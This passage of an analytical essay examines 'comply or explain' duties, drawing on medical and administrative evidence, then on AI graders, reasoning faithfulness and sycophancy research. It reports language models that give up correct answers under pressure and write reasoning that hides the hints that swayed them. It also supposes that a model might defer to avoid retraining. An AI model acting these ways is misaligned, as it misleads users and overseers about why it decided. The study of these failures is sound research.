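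In some practices, a doctor who tried to prescribe an antibiotic for one of these infections had to respond to a prompt for a written justification. The software placed the answer in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. If the doctor wrote nothing, the software recorded that no justification was given. The doctor could avoid either entry by cancelling the prescription. Other practices received a list of alternative treatments on screen, or monthly emails comparing each doctor with the best performers, and some received a combination.

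| | Inappropriate prescribing at start | After 18 months | Fall beyond control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even in the control group, whose doctors had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. Requiring doctors to type a sentence of justification reduced it by another seven points. The list of alternatives also interrupted doctors, but without requiring reasons, and its estimated effect was only two points smaller. Part of the justification's effect may therefore have come from the interruption.

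A smaller pilot of the same methods, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no such benefit. Antibiotic prescribing for infections that don't call for it fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole pilot, but none of the methods had a significant effect. The overall fall was so large that there may have been little left for a prompt to improve.

The effect of asking for justifications in the main trial also depended on continuing to ask. Infection Control Today reported that in the 12 months after the researchers ended all the interventions, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. (The starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial.) The gap between the two groups shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. In the peer-comparison group, prescribing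 rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still 5.5 points below the control group.

Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports the researchers' suggestion that comparison had made careful prescribing part of how doctors saw themselves, whereas justification relied on prompts in the record. That seems plausible, because more of the improvement should have lasted if writing justifications had persuaded doctors that the guidelines were right. The rebound looks more like a response to no longer having to explain departures, although doctors had also lost a regular reminder of the guideline.

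Prescribing fewer antibiotics could also leave some patients without a drug they need, so the researchers checked how many untreated patients returned within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was about 0.4% in the control group. It was significantly higher in only one group, at about 1.4%, where doctors had to justify prescriptions and also received comparisons with their peers. Because the trial compared several groups, this difference could be chance, or the two pressures together could have led some doctors to withhold antibiotics that patients needed. A return visit isn't necessarily a serious harm, but it is the trial's closest measure of whether doctors stopped departing from advice when they had good reason to.

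The trial could not have found many cases where requiring an explanation deterred a justified departure, because the researchers had chosen diagnoses for which the guideline is almost always right. Nearly every departure they prevented was a mistake. The trial is therefore good evidence that a visible explanation deters careless departures. A harder test would use diagnoses where antibiotics are sometimes the correct treatment, such as sinusitis and sore throats. The pilot included these, and none of its methods had a significant effect.

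### Drug-safety alerts

Hospital software also warns doctors about allergies, risky drug combinations and excessive doses, and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. Even so, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

The reasons doctors enter for overriding drug warnings are mostly of little use. Grizzle and colleagues (2007) examined the reasons that prescribers at six US veterans' hospitals gave for overriding warnings about drug interactions. Pharmacists need these reasons to decide whether an order is safe to fill, but only about a fifth of those given for overriding the most serious warnings were clinically useful for that purpose. The software accepts a stock phrase or a few stray characters, and nobody sends the entry back.

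People who give poor reasons for overriding advice may still have decided well. In a study of outpatient prescribing, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about half of medication alerts, and reviewers judged 53% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. The proportion ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with weak kidneys. Many allergy alerts concern a drug that the patient has already taken safely, so overriding them is sensible. But the doctors seem to have carried the habit of overriding over to alerts that deserved attention.

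The antibiotic trial had a very different result, although doctors there also had to enter only a few words. Its prompt appeared for a narrow group of diagnoses, gave good advice, and put the doctor's answer where colleagues would see it. Drug alerts appear many times a day and are often irrelevant, and hardly anyone reads the answers. A doctor who must give reasons for rejecting dozens of pointless warnings soon starts entering the same phrase for all of them.

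### Job centres in Poland

From 2014, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. People in the third profile, whom the algorithm classed as furthest from finding work, qualified for very little. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the algorithm assigned a profile. The clerk could change the profile but had to justify doing so.

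Clerks changed only 0.58% of the computer's profiles, according to official figures cited in a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. They had little time, some feared trouble with their supervisors, and some thought the computer more objective than they were. This looks closer to the conformity that critics of the duty to explain fear than any other setting in which professionals must give reasons for an override.

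The figure is real, but people often read too much into it. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so a low rate of changes could in principle reflect a good algorithm, though it would have to be very good. If one profile in twenty was wrong and every change was a correction, the clerks fixed about one mistake in nine. The official count could also miss informal overrides. A clerk who thought a profile too harsh might have got a better one by rewording a question or suggesting another answer, which would have left no explanation on file.

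As in Kentucky, there was no comparison group without the duty. Busy clerks might have accepted nearly every profile even if they could have changed it with one click. Fear of a supervisor is more plausibly an effect of the duty, since a written justification gives the supervisor something to object to. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had set it up.

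Having to justify departures was a heavier burden for the clerks than for the Kentucky judges, who could not easily lose their jobs over two words on the phone. The clerks also had less at stake in getting the decision right, since most of the harm from a wrong profile fell on the unemployed person. The threshold model predicts few departures here. But the burden of justification alone does not explain the pattern in the table, because doctors who had to enter a few words about antibiotics behaved very differently from those who had to enter a few words about drug alerts.

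| Duty | Cost of explaining | Quality of advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges give a reason for setting money bail against advice | A few spoken words | Disputed, because the cutoff was a political choice | Lenient bail rose by about 15 points, but judges still overrode most recommendations |
| Maryland judges note a reason for sentencing outside the range | A short entry on a worksheet | About one worksheet in ten miscalculated | Sentences moved towards mistaken recommendations |
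| Doctors justify antibiotics in the patient's record | A sentence that colleagues can read | Very good for the diagnoses chosen | Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 points more than in the control group, then mostly rebounded when the duty ended |
| Doctors give a reason for overriding a drug alert | A few seconds, many times a day | Mixed, with many irrelevant alerts | Doctors overrode about half to nearly all alerts, often with uninformative reasons |
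| Polish clerks justify changing a profile | Time, and possible trouble with a supervisor | Unknown | Clerks changed fewer than 1 profile in 100 |

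## What would make explaining costly for an AI system?

Some of the Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors, and they had little time to write justifications. A language model can write a fluent explanation in seconds with almost no effort. Any sizeable burden on explaining has to come from the people who train and deploy the model, and they can create one without meaning to. If they don't, explanations may become so easy to produce that readers learn very little from them.

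### Which human costs carry over

Writing an explanation takes an AI system almost no effort compared with a person. If a hospital manager earns $40 an hour and takes 15 minutes to explain a departure from advice, her explanation costs $10. If the hospital pays $10 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) for a language model, a 200-token explanation costs a fifth of a cent, or one five-thousandth as much.

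Finding the reasons can take more work than writing them down. The hospital's ordering system may have to search recall notices and compare delivery records, but it needs to do most of that anyway to decide well. Explaining becomes much of a burden only if someone limits the system's text or time. If the system has 4,000 tokens for each order, a 500-token explanation leaves an eighth less for comparing the suppliers. Developers would create a similar burden if they penalised long answers during training.

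Delay carries over more directly from people to AI systems. If a departure from advice has to wait six hours for a manager to read the explanation, the medicine arrives six hours later whether a person or a machine wrote the explanation. The system should take that into account by following the pharmacist's advice when two suppliers are about equally good and a ward is running out. But a system trained to complete as many orders as possible might follow the advice to avoid the delay even when the order could easily wait.

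It is harder to say whether an AI system can feel embarrassment. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats it as an open question whether Claude has any kind of consciousness. A model could still act as if contradicting an expert were awkward, because it learned from human writing, in which people often soften their disagreements or keep quiet about them.

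Blame and career risk affect people mostly through fear. A clerk who sees a colleague get into trouble may change fewer profiles. A penalty can change a model's behavior through training, even if the model has no information about it. Suppose hospitals complain when the ordering system departs from advice and gets it wrong, and the developer uses those complaints in training. The system will then depart from advice less often. When it follows bad advice, the complaint goes to the pharmacist and never reaches the developer. This recreates the one-sided blame penalty of the threshold model.

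Being overruled can have the same effect if the developer counts every overruled decision as a mistake when retraining the model, even when the manager was wrong. The effect also spreads further than it would among people, because every hospital that uses the model gets the retrained version.

A model could also defer to avoid being retrained, which would be closer to the career risk that people face. Anthropic asks Claude not to do this. It wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks anyone is watching, and not to undermine legitimate attempts to retrain it.

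### How a grader could teach deference

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common.

In an invented example, a grader passes or fails each decision the ordering system makes when it disagrees with the pharmacist. The grader passes 95% of right decisions to follow her but only 80% of right departures. It also passes 40% of wrong decisions to follow her, because taking a pharmacist's advice looks reasonable, and only 10% of wrong departures. If p is the probability that the system's own option is right, its chances of a pass are:

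Departing: 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p)

Following: 0.95(1 − p) + 0.40p

Departing is more likely to pass than following only when p is above 0.68. At 0.65, a departure passes about 55% of the time and following passes about 59% of the time, so training favours following the advice even though it is probably wrong. The earlier model gave the same threshold for a justification cost of 2 and a blame penalty of 5, but here the threshold arises without anyone penalising the system for explaining or telling it to defer.

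The table shows the grader's two biases separately, applied to the earlier set of 100 disagreements, for an agent whose p is accurate. The unbiased grader passes 95% of right decisions and 10% of wrong ones.

| Grader | Threshold | Departures | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.500 | 100 | 65.5 |
| Harsher on right departures | 0.548 | 100 | 65.5 |
| Easier on wrong decisions to follow | 0.607 | 60 | 61.5 |
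| Both | 0.680 | 30 | 52.5 |

The grader's harshness toward good departures does no damage by itself here, but the margin is small because the least confident departures have a p of 0.55. Its leniency toward bad compliance does more damage. A developer who checked only whether the grader treated departures fairly would miss the larger bias.

A grader could acquire these biases unintentionally. It may not have seen the recall notice that justified a departure. Its instructions may give an expert's answer as the model answer, so that every departure initially looks like a mistake. The duty to explain can also contribute, because only departures come with an explanation in which to find fault. If a grader failed 15% of correct departures over a clumsy sentence in the explanation, the pass rate for such departures would fall from 95% to about 81%.

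OpenAI uses an automated grader to measure how well its models comply with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave. The grader is a model, GPT-5 Thinking, whose instructions include the Spec. When OpenAI tested the scoring rubrics on responses that people had already labelled, it traced disagreements to errors in the rubric, in the grader's interpretation of it, or in the human label.

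This grader measures behaviour and isn't evidence that training has taught any model to defer, but a grader that supplies training rewards could make the same kinds of error. High overall accuracy would not rule them out. If 95 of 100 decisions followed the advice and the grader judged all of those correctly, it could fail five excellent departures and still be 95% accurate.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic says that training Claude on even narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Its example is a rule always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotional topics. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it didn't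 help the person might come to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. Similarly, a model that learned to follow pharmacists' advice because graders rarely objected might become just as defensive with engineers and accountants.

### When explanations cost nothing

Graders can also be biased towards departures. Suppose a grader passes 95% of right decisions, whether the system followed the advice or departed from it, and 40% of wrong decisions to follow. Suppose also that the system's explanations are so convincing that the grader passes 70% of wrong departures. The system then passes more often by departing whenever p, the probability that the advice is wrong, is above about 0.31. It therefore learns to reject some advice that it estimates is probably right, because its explanations often persuade the grader to pass wrong departures.

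In Stephenson's theory of court review, an explanation is informative partly because it takes effort to write, so an agency that doubts its own rule won't bother to write a good explanation. This no longer holds when a good explanation takes no effort. Suppose 60 of 100 departures from advice are careful and 40 are careless. If people write a convincing explanation for 90% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones, a human reader who sees a convincing explanation can be 87% sure that the departure was careful. If a language model writes a convincing explanation for all 100, the reader can be only 60% sure, the same as without an explanation.

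The boilerplate also becomes harder to recognise. When a tired doctor types a stray character into a drug-alert box, it is easy to spot. A language model can mention the right ward, the right medicine and last month's delivery times, which makes its entry look specific to the case. Arcot and colleagues sorted company explanations by whether they named circumstances that a reader could verify, and an entry like this would pass that test. It might still be boilerplate. If the model could swap the suppliers' names, change a few details and defend the opposite choice just as well, the explanation gives little information about why it chose as it did.

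Still, explanations that take little effort to produce have an advantage, because they give an accurate agent no reason to suppress a good departure. But they take time to read. A manager who gets 60 a day would need three hours to read them at three minutes each, and will skim if she doesn't have that long. Such an explanation may still be worth reading if its reasons are true. The pharmacist, for example, could learn from one about a recall she had missed.

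### Do stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Doubts about whether such reasoning is faithful go back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the study as showing that models could write out reasoning that rationalised answers drawn from superficial cues in the prompt. In one test, Turpin's team arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on some tasks.

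Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using it. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation was not evidence of an honest one.

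The professor's opinion is advice, so in those cases the model followed an adviser but wrote as though it had worked out the answer itself. A comply-or-explain log would not record the false reasoning, because it leaves out decisions to follow advice.

Hidden influences can also cause departures. The ordering system might favour whichever supplier comes first in a list, then give delivery times as its reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for this kind of mismatch without planting any hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. The ordering system, for example, would agree both that the first supplier is better than the second and that the second is better than the first. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but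 not entirely.

Whether a model acknowledges an influence may depend on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds for advice, a log could be quite reliable about the advice a system distrusted but omit nearly all the advice it relied on. That would suit a duty that covers only departures. But the experiment tested one older model on puzzles, and other work cited in *Lie to Me* found that models can look faithful while leaving out key factors, and that the extent of this varies sharply between model families.

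Another test is whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models for how often the answer depended on each step, and how often a single step was enough to recover it. On judging sentiment and solving maths problems, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus needed fewer than 18% of their steps. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, needed 74% to 88% on five of six tasks.

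The study attributes the faithfulness to the training rather than to visible reasoning alone, because Grok-4 was less faithful on sentiment with its reasoning mode on than with it off. The exception among o4-mini's six tasks was MedQA, a set of medical questions and the task closest to the hospital's, where the model needed only 24% of its steps.

A reasoning step can be accurate even if the model didn't need it to reach its answer, just as a doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and still give accurate reasons for the diagnosis afterwards. A model can also depend on every line it wrote and still omit the hint that changed its answer. Together, the results suggest that a manager can't treat an AI system's log entry as a record of how it decided. The entry can still be useful for its claims about the suppliers, because a recalled batch is a good reason to switch whether or not it was the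 system's reason.

### What developers ask of a model that disagrees

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to follow their published documents, so the guidance on disagreement in those documents should influence what graders reward. Anthropic wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. It also counts a deliberately vague answer given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

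Anthropic expects more deference to instructions. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. More generally, Anthropic wants Claude to have a strong presumption in favour of conventional, expected behaviour. If departing from it seems warranted, Claude should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, preferably before starting the task.

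Anthropic bases this on Claude's situation. Claude often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and can reach a harmful conclusion through a series of plausible steps. Someone may also be trying to deceive it, and many copies may repeat the same mistake. In the threshold model, most of these are reasons for an agent to lower its estimate of how likely it is to be right, not reasons to put an extra burden on departures once it has done so.

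The pharmacist's position under these rules depends on her role. Anthropic calls those whose instructions Claude should act on "principals". They are Anthropic itself, the business that deploys the model, and the users. A pharmacist whom the system merely consults is probably not a principal, so her recommendation is information to weigh rather than an order. The hospital, as the business deploying the system, could instruct it to explain every departure from her advice.

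It would have to give that instruction, because Anthropic imposes no general comply-or-explain duty. Claude must be open about declining all or part of a task, but it may keep its reasons to itself if that seems prudent. When Claude does show its reasoning, Anthropic wants that reasoning to reflect what really drives the model's behaviour, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning often failed to do.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that this means understanding what people want and using judgement where the instructions run out, rather than obeying literally. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what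 the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. It should also flag any disagreements with people's decisions.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a model that has to book a business trip to London within 24 hours and for no more than $4,000. It must stay within those limits even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. A good explanation would not make a $4,200 booking acceptable, so the rule is stricter than comply or explain.

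For many instructions, then, both companies want something closer to "comply and explain", in which the model does as it is told and says that it disagrees. The usual duty leaves no record of disagreements that end in compliance, and applying "comply and explain" to advice would create one. An agent that flagged these disagreements would still follow some wrong advice, but the pharmacist would know which orders to recheck.

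Neither document shows how models behave in practice. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. A recalled batch is one such easy case, and a case involving a pharmacist with a good record and a system with a 60% hunch is much harder.

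## Do language models follow worse advice, and does asking for reasons change that?

Language models sometimes drop a correct answer because someone tells them it is wrong. The best current models rarely do this on problems they can solve, while some weaker ones give up most of their correct answers. Models also reject good advice, and instructions that reduce one of these errors usually increase the other. Letting a model reason before it decides can reduce both. But nobody appears to have tested how a duty to explain only departures from advice affects models.

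### When a user or an expert disagrees

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) summarises two studies of it from 2023. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several AI assistants and linked it to training on human preferences. Laban and colleagues found that models often dropped a correct answer when a user challenged it, and that the wording of the challenge mattered.

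Newer models can be much harder to sway. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), models checked correct solutions to problems in statics, the study of forces in structures at rest, while a student insisted that the work was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work 96.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.5%. Some failures were on problems that the model couldn't solve itself. On problems they had solved, the proprietary models rejected 12.4% of the correct solutions, with rates from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

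Models may be easier to sway when they work as agents. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents reversed a correct judgement in 13% to 27.5% of trials when a user asserted something false. The rate for o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model, was 18%.

Wrong advice can mislead a language model more often when it is attributed to an expert. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 300 multiple-choice questions that it had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. Without advice, the model got about 1% of them wrong. A short note naming a wrong option raised the error rate to 21.7% when it came just after the options. A note that came before the question and included a persuasive false argument raised it to 67.2%. Naming a professor as the source, instead of another participant, raised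 the error rate by about 10 percentage points for the short note and 25 points for the note with an argument.

Citing an authority doesn't always make models more likely to give in, though. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), five models that handle images and text gave in more often to a plain wrong statement (58% on average) than to a claim from an authority (45%).

A model that resists one kind of pressure may give in to another. Ni cites a study in which a note from a "verified source" reversed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Yet among the proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in most often to the insistent students.

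Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar inconsistency in eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When a user stated the opposite opinion on a moral question, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without pressure. When the user only questioned its answer, the increase was 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 points after an opinion and 22 after a question. An adviser's recommendation is more like a stated opinion, so testing a model only by asking "Are you sure?" is a poor way to predict how it will treat advice.

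### When other models disagree

Advice can also come from other AI systems. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each model answered alone, and then again after six other agents had agreed on a wrong answer. The largest models from five families lost an average of 23.5% of their correct answers, with losses ranging from 10% for Llama 3.1-405B to almost 40% for Gemma 2-27B. The average rose to 31.3% when the other agents had been right in earlier rounds.

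When the six agents were right, Llama 3.1-405B corrected 29% of the answers it had got wrong when answering alone, and Qwen2-72B corrected 56%. The much smaller Qwen2-7B followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right (98.7%) or wrong (95.3%).

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a larger test on 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They used MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), GPQA (hard science questions), and SimpleQA (short factual questions with no answer options).

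| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers switched to match one wrong model | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Correct answers switched to match four wrong models | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected to match a unanimous right group | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

When four peers gave wrong answers on MMLU, one model gave up 1.8% of its correct answers and another gave up 83.7%. Models with more knowledge conformed less, but larger models did not conform less than smaller ones.

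Giving up a correct answer can be reasonable. The models could answer only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on their own. A model with that record should usually switch when several others agree on a different answer, even though it will lose some of its few correct ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the source's reliability alone was not the best basis for deciding when to defer for any of nine models, because the value of advice also depends on the competence of the model receiving it.

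### Rejecting good advice

The models in Hussain and Nielbo's test failed to correct about 40% of their wrong MMLU answers even when every other model gave the right one. Weng and colleagues had the six agents give wrong answers for several rounds and then a right one. The five large models then got wrong 47.2% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, apparently because the agents that now agreed with them had been wrong before.

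*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would use a stranger's report. A model had to guess which of two urns a coloured chip came from, and another participant reported the colour of a second chip. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the models weren't told this. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the report as worthless in 73% of sessions, while Claude Opus 5 never did.

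At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% of reports from those described as white. This disparity is harder to defend than ignoring a stranger with no track record. At low effort, warning the model that reports were sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled or tripled the rate at which it discarded them, but only slightly reduced how much the model relied on the reports it still used.

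Attempts to make models firmer can have the same side effect. Hussain and Nielbo tested a prompt, Reflection, that asks a model to double-check its answer. On MMLU, models given the prompt kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers when their peers were wrong, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when their peers were right. At those rates, the prompt helps only if the other models are wrong in more than about 66% of disagreements. With an adviser like the pharmacist, who is right in four out of five, it would preserve about two correct answers in every 100 disagreements and block about twelve corrections.

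Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that many methods for reducing sycophancy face this trade-off, including some that retrain the model. In a test that supplied only wrong advice, all of the added resistance to advice would look like an improvement.

### Room to reason, and when

Reasoning can reduce both errors because it gives the model information beyond its first answer and the advice. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions, told them their answer didn't seem right, and varied how much they could write before answering again. With up to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B dropped 8.4% of its correct answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it dropped 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

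Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If its first answers are right with probability a, and it drops a share k of the right ones and corrects a share c of the wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

The challenge therefore raises accuracy whenever a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this break-even point is 76%. The model's accuracy before the challenge was 66%, so the challenge improved it, by 5.7 points. A model that was right 90% of the time and changed its answers at the same rates would have become less accurate.

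Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning helped most on MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. On those subjects, it raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.2 points and the share of wrong answers they corrected by 9.6 points. On subjects that mostly test memory, it made no clear difference to either.

Step-by-step reasoning makes some models more likely to follow wrong advice. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in six older models. Without reasoning, GPT-3.5 gave up 77% of its correct answers when a supposed Stanford professor suggested a wrong one. Reasoning lowered that rate to 44%, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 16% to 25%. Some of the written reasoning contained calculation errors or one-sided arguments that supported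 the professor's answer.

Huang and Zhang found that two models responded differently to pressure on arithmetic problems. Under most forms of polite pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed fresh calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually didn't recalculate, and when a user confidently stated the opposite answer, it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

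The order of reasoning and advice also matters. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on 100 questions that it got right only some of the time. In some runs but not in others, Ni showed the model its own earlier reasoning and answer before giving it the advice.

| | Earlier reasoning not shown | Earlier reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost after a wrong note | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Correct answers lost after a wrong note with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
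| Wrong answers corrected after a right note | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a right note with a true argument | 95.0% | 71.4% |

Having its reasoning on record made the model more likely to keep its answer, right or wrong, though a good argument could still change that answer. Correct reasoning helped the model keep a correct answer about as well when Ni attributed the reasoning to another participant, so the effect probably doesn't come from the model favoring its own work. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) also found that several models were more likely to keep an earlier choice when they could see it. In the 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who took a position first mostly defended it afterward, too.

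Reasons that a model writes after its final answer cannot change that answer. A comply-or-explain duty could still affect the answer, because the model is told before it answers that it may have to give reasons.

### Reasons for someone else

A model uses step-by-step reasoning to reach an answer, whether or not that answer follows the advice, so results about such reasoning don't tell us much about a duty to explain departures to a reader.

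*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) varied whether models had to explain their choices between risky options, but the models had no adviser to disagree with. They gave no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a longer mathematical one. Giving the one-sentence explanation made most models' choices more rational, and the mathematical explanation often did worse than the short one.

Two prompts required a reason for following advice, whereas a comply-or-explain duty requires one for departing from it. Hussain and Nielbo told models to give up their own answer only for a reason they could name. The share of correct MMLU answers that the models kept rose by 4.9 points, and the share of corrections they accepted fell by 10.7 points. Lee gave Qwen3-4B a similar instruction, with short replies, and found no measurable effect.

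Requiring models to give a reason for rejecting advice might make them follow it more often, if requiring a reason for accepting it makes them follow it less. This is only a guess, because Hussain and Nielbo's models had to answer immediately and so wrote no reasons for anyone to read.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) uses the most realistic setting. Models including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 played an auditor estimating a figure in a client's accounts, and someone then told them, without offering evidence, that their estimate was too high or too low. When the partner in charge of the audit said this, the average estimate shifted significantly in nine of twelve model settings. The client's finance chief had much less influence. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never moved closer to the client's own figure when he told them to.

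Every answer in Wang's experiment included a short rationale, so requiring reasons doesn't stop models from changing their estimates without evidence. But there was no comparison group that answered without giving reasons, so we can't tell whether the requirement had any effect. There was no correct estimate, so a model that changed its answer wasn't necessarily making a mistake. GPT-6 and Opus moved almost entirely towards the more cautious figure, which an audit firm might welcome.

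When the model revised an estimate, it usually justified the new figure using the case materials. In only a minority of its rationales did it mention the person who had objected, so a manager reading them would seldom learn that the model had deferred.

Arnold and colleagues tested another form of accountability by telling models they would be scored on how well they judged the reporter's reliability. When the models didn't find out whether the reports were true, this mostly backfired. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort began by treating the report as worthless in at least 97% of sessions, although Haiku 4.5 discarded fewer reports than before and Opus 5 didn't change. When Luna learned after each round whether the report had been true, its average estimate of the reporter's reliability rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over twelve rounds, close to the true value of 0.8. Feedback may also have helped the human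 forecasters Chang and colleagues studied.

A model's deference may not depend much on who it thinks will judge its answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied who models believed the judge would be. The models kept using the information they were given, even when they were no longer acting as the user's assistant. Knowing that a manager will read the log might therefore put less pressure on a model than on a clerk.

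### An experiment on the duty itself

The hospital example could become a direct test. A model chooses between two suppliers after an adviser recommends one, and the researchers know which supplier is better. They first have the model make each choice several times without advice, in separate sessions, to learn which supplier it picks and how consistently. They don't show it those earlier answers, because Ni's results suggest it would stick to them.

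The researchers then randomly assign each run of the model to one of three rules: explain nothing, explain only departures from the advice, or explain every decision. The model learns the rule before it sees the advice. It has the same room to reason privately under all three rules, because otherwise a model that had to explain itself might do better just because it wrote more, as Lee's models did. It writes any explanation after deciding, for a reader who can send the explanation back. A fourth group could explain only decisions to follow the advice, to test whether having to explain pushes models towards whichever choice needs no explanation.

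The adviser is right 80% of the time in one half of the experiment and 50% in the other, and the model is given the figure. In some cases, only the model receives a decisive fact, such as a recall notice. If it still follows the advice in those cases, the reason cannot be that the adviser knows more.

The researchers could award 10 points for a right decision and deduct 0, 2, 5 or 10 points for each explanation. If only departures need explaining, the threshold model predicts that an accurate agent will depart when it is more than 50%, 60% or 75% sure that departing is right, for deductions of 0, 2 and 5 points respectively, and will never depart when the deduction is 10. If every decision needs explaining, the deduction is the same whether or not the agent departs, so the threshold stays at 50%.

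Models may not respond to points in this way. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), seven open models could consult an expert in exchange for a point deduction. At the largest deduction, a model scored lower with a correct answer from the expert than with a wrong answer of its own, yet the models consulted the expert between 21% and 94% of the time. The 10-point deduction would test whether a model ignores deductions altogether. The researchers should also try a penalty that doesn't depend on points, such as making the explanation use up part of a limited number of tokens.

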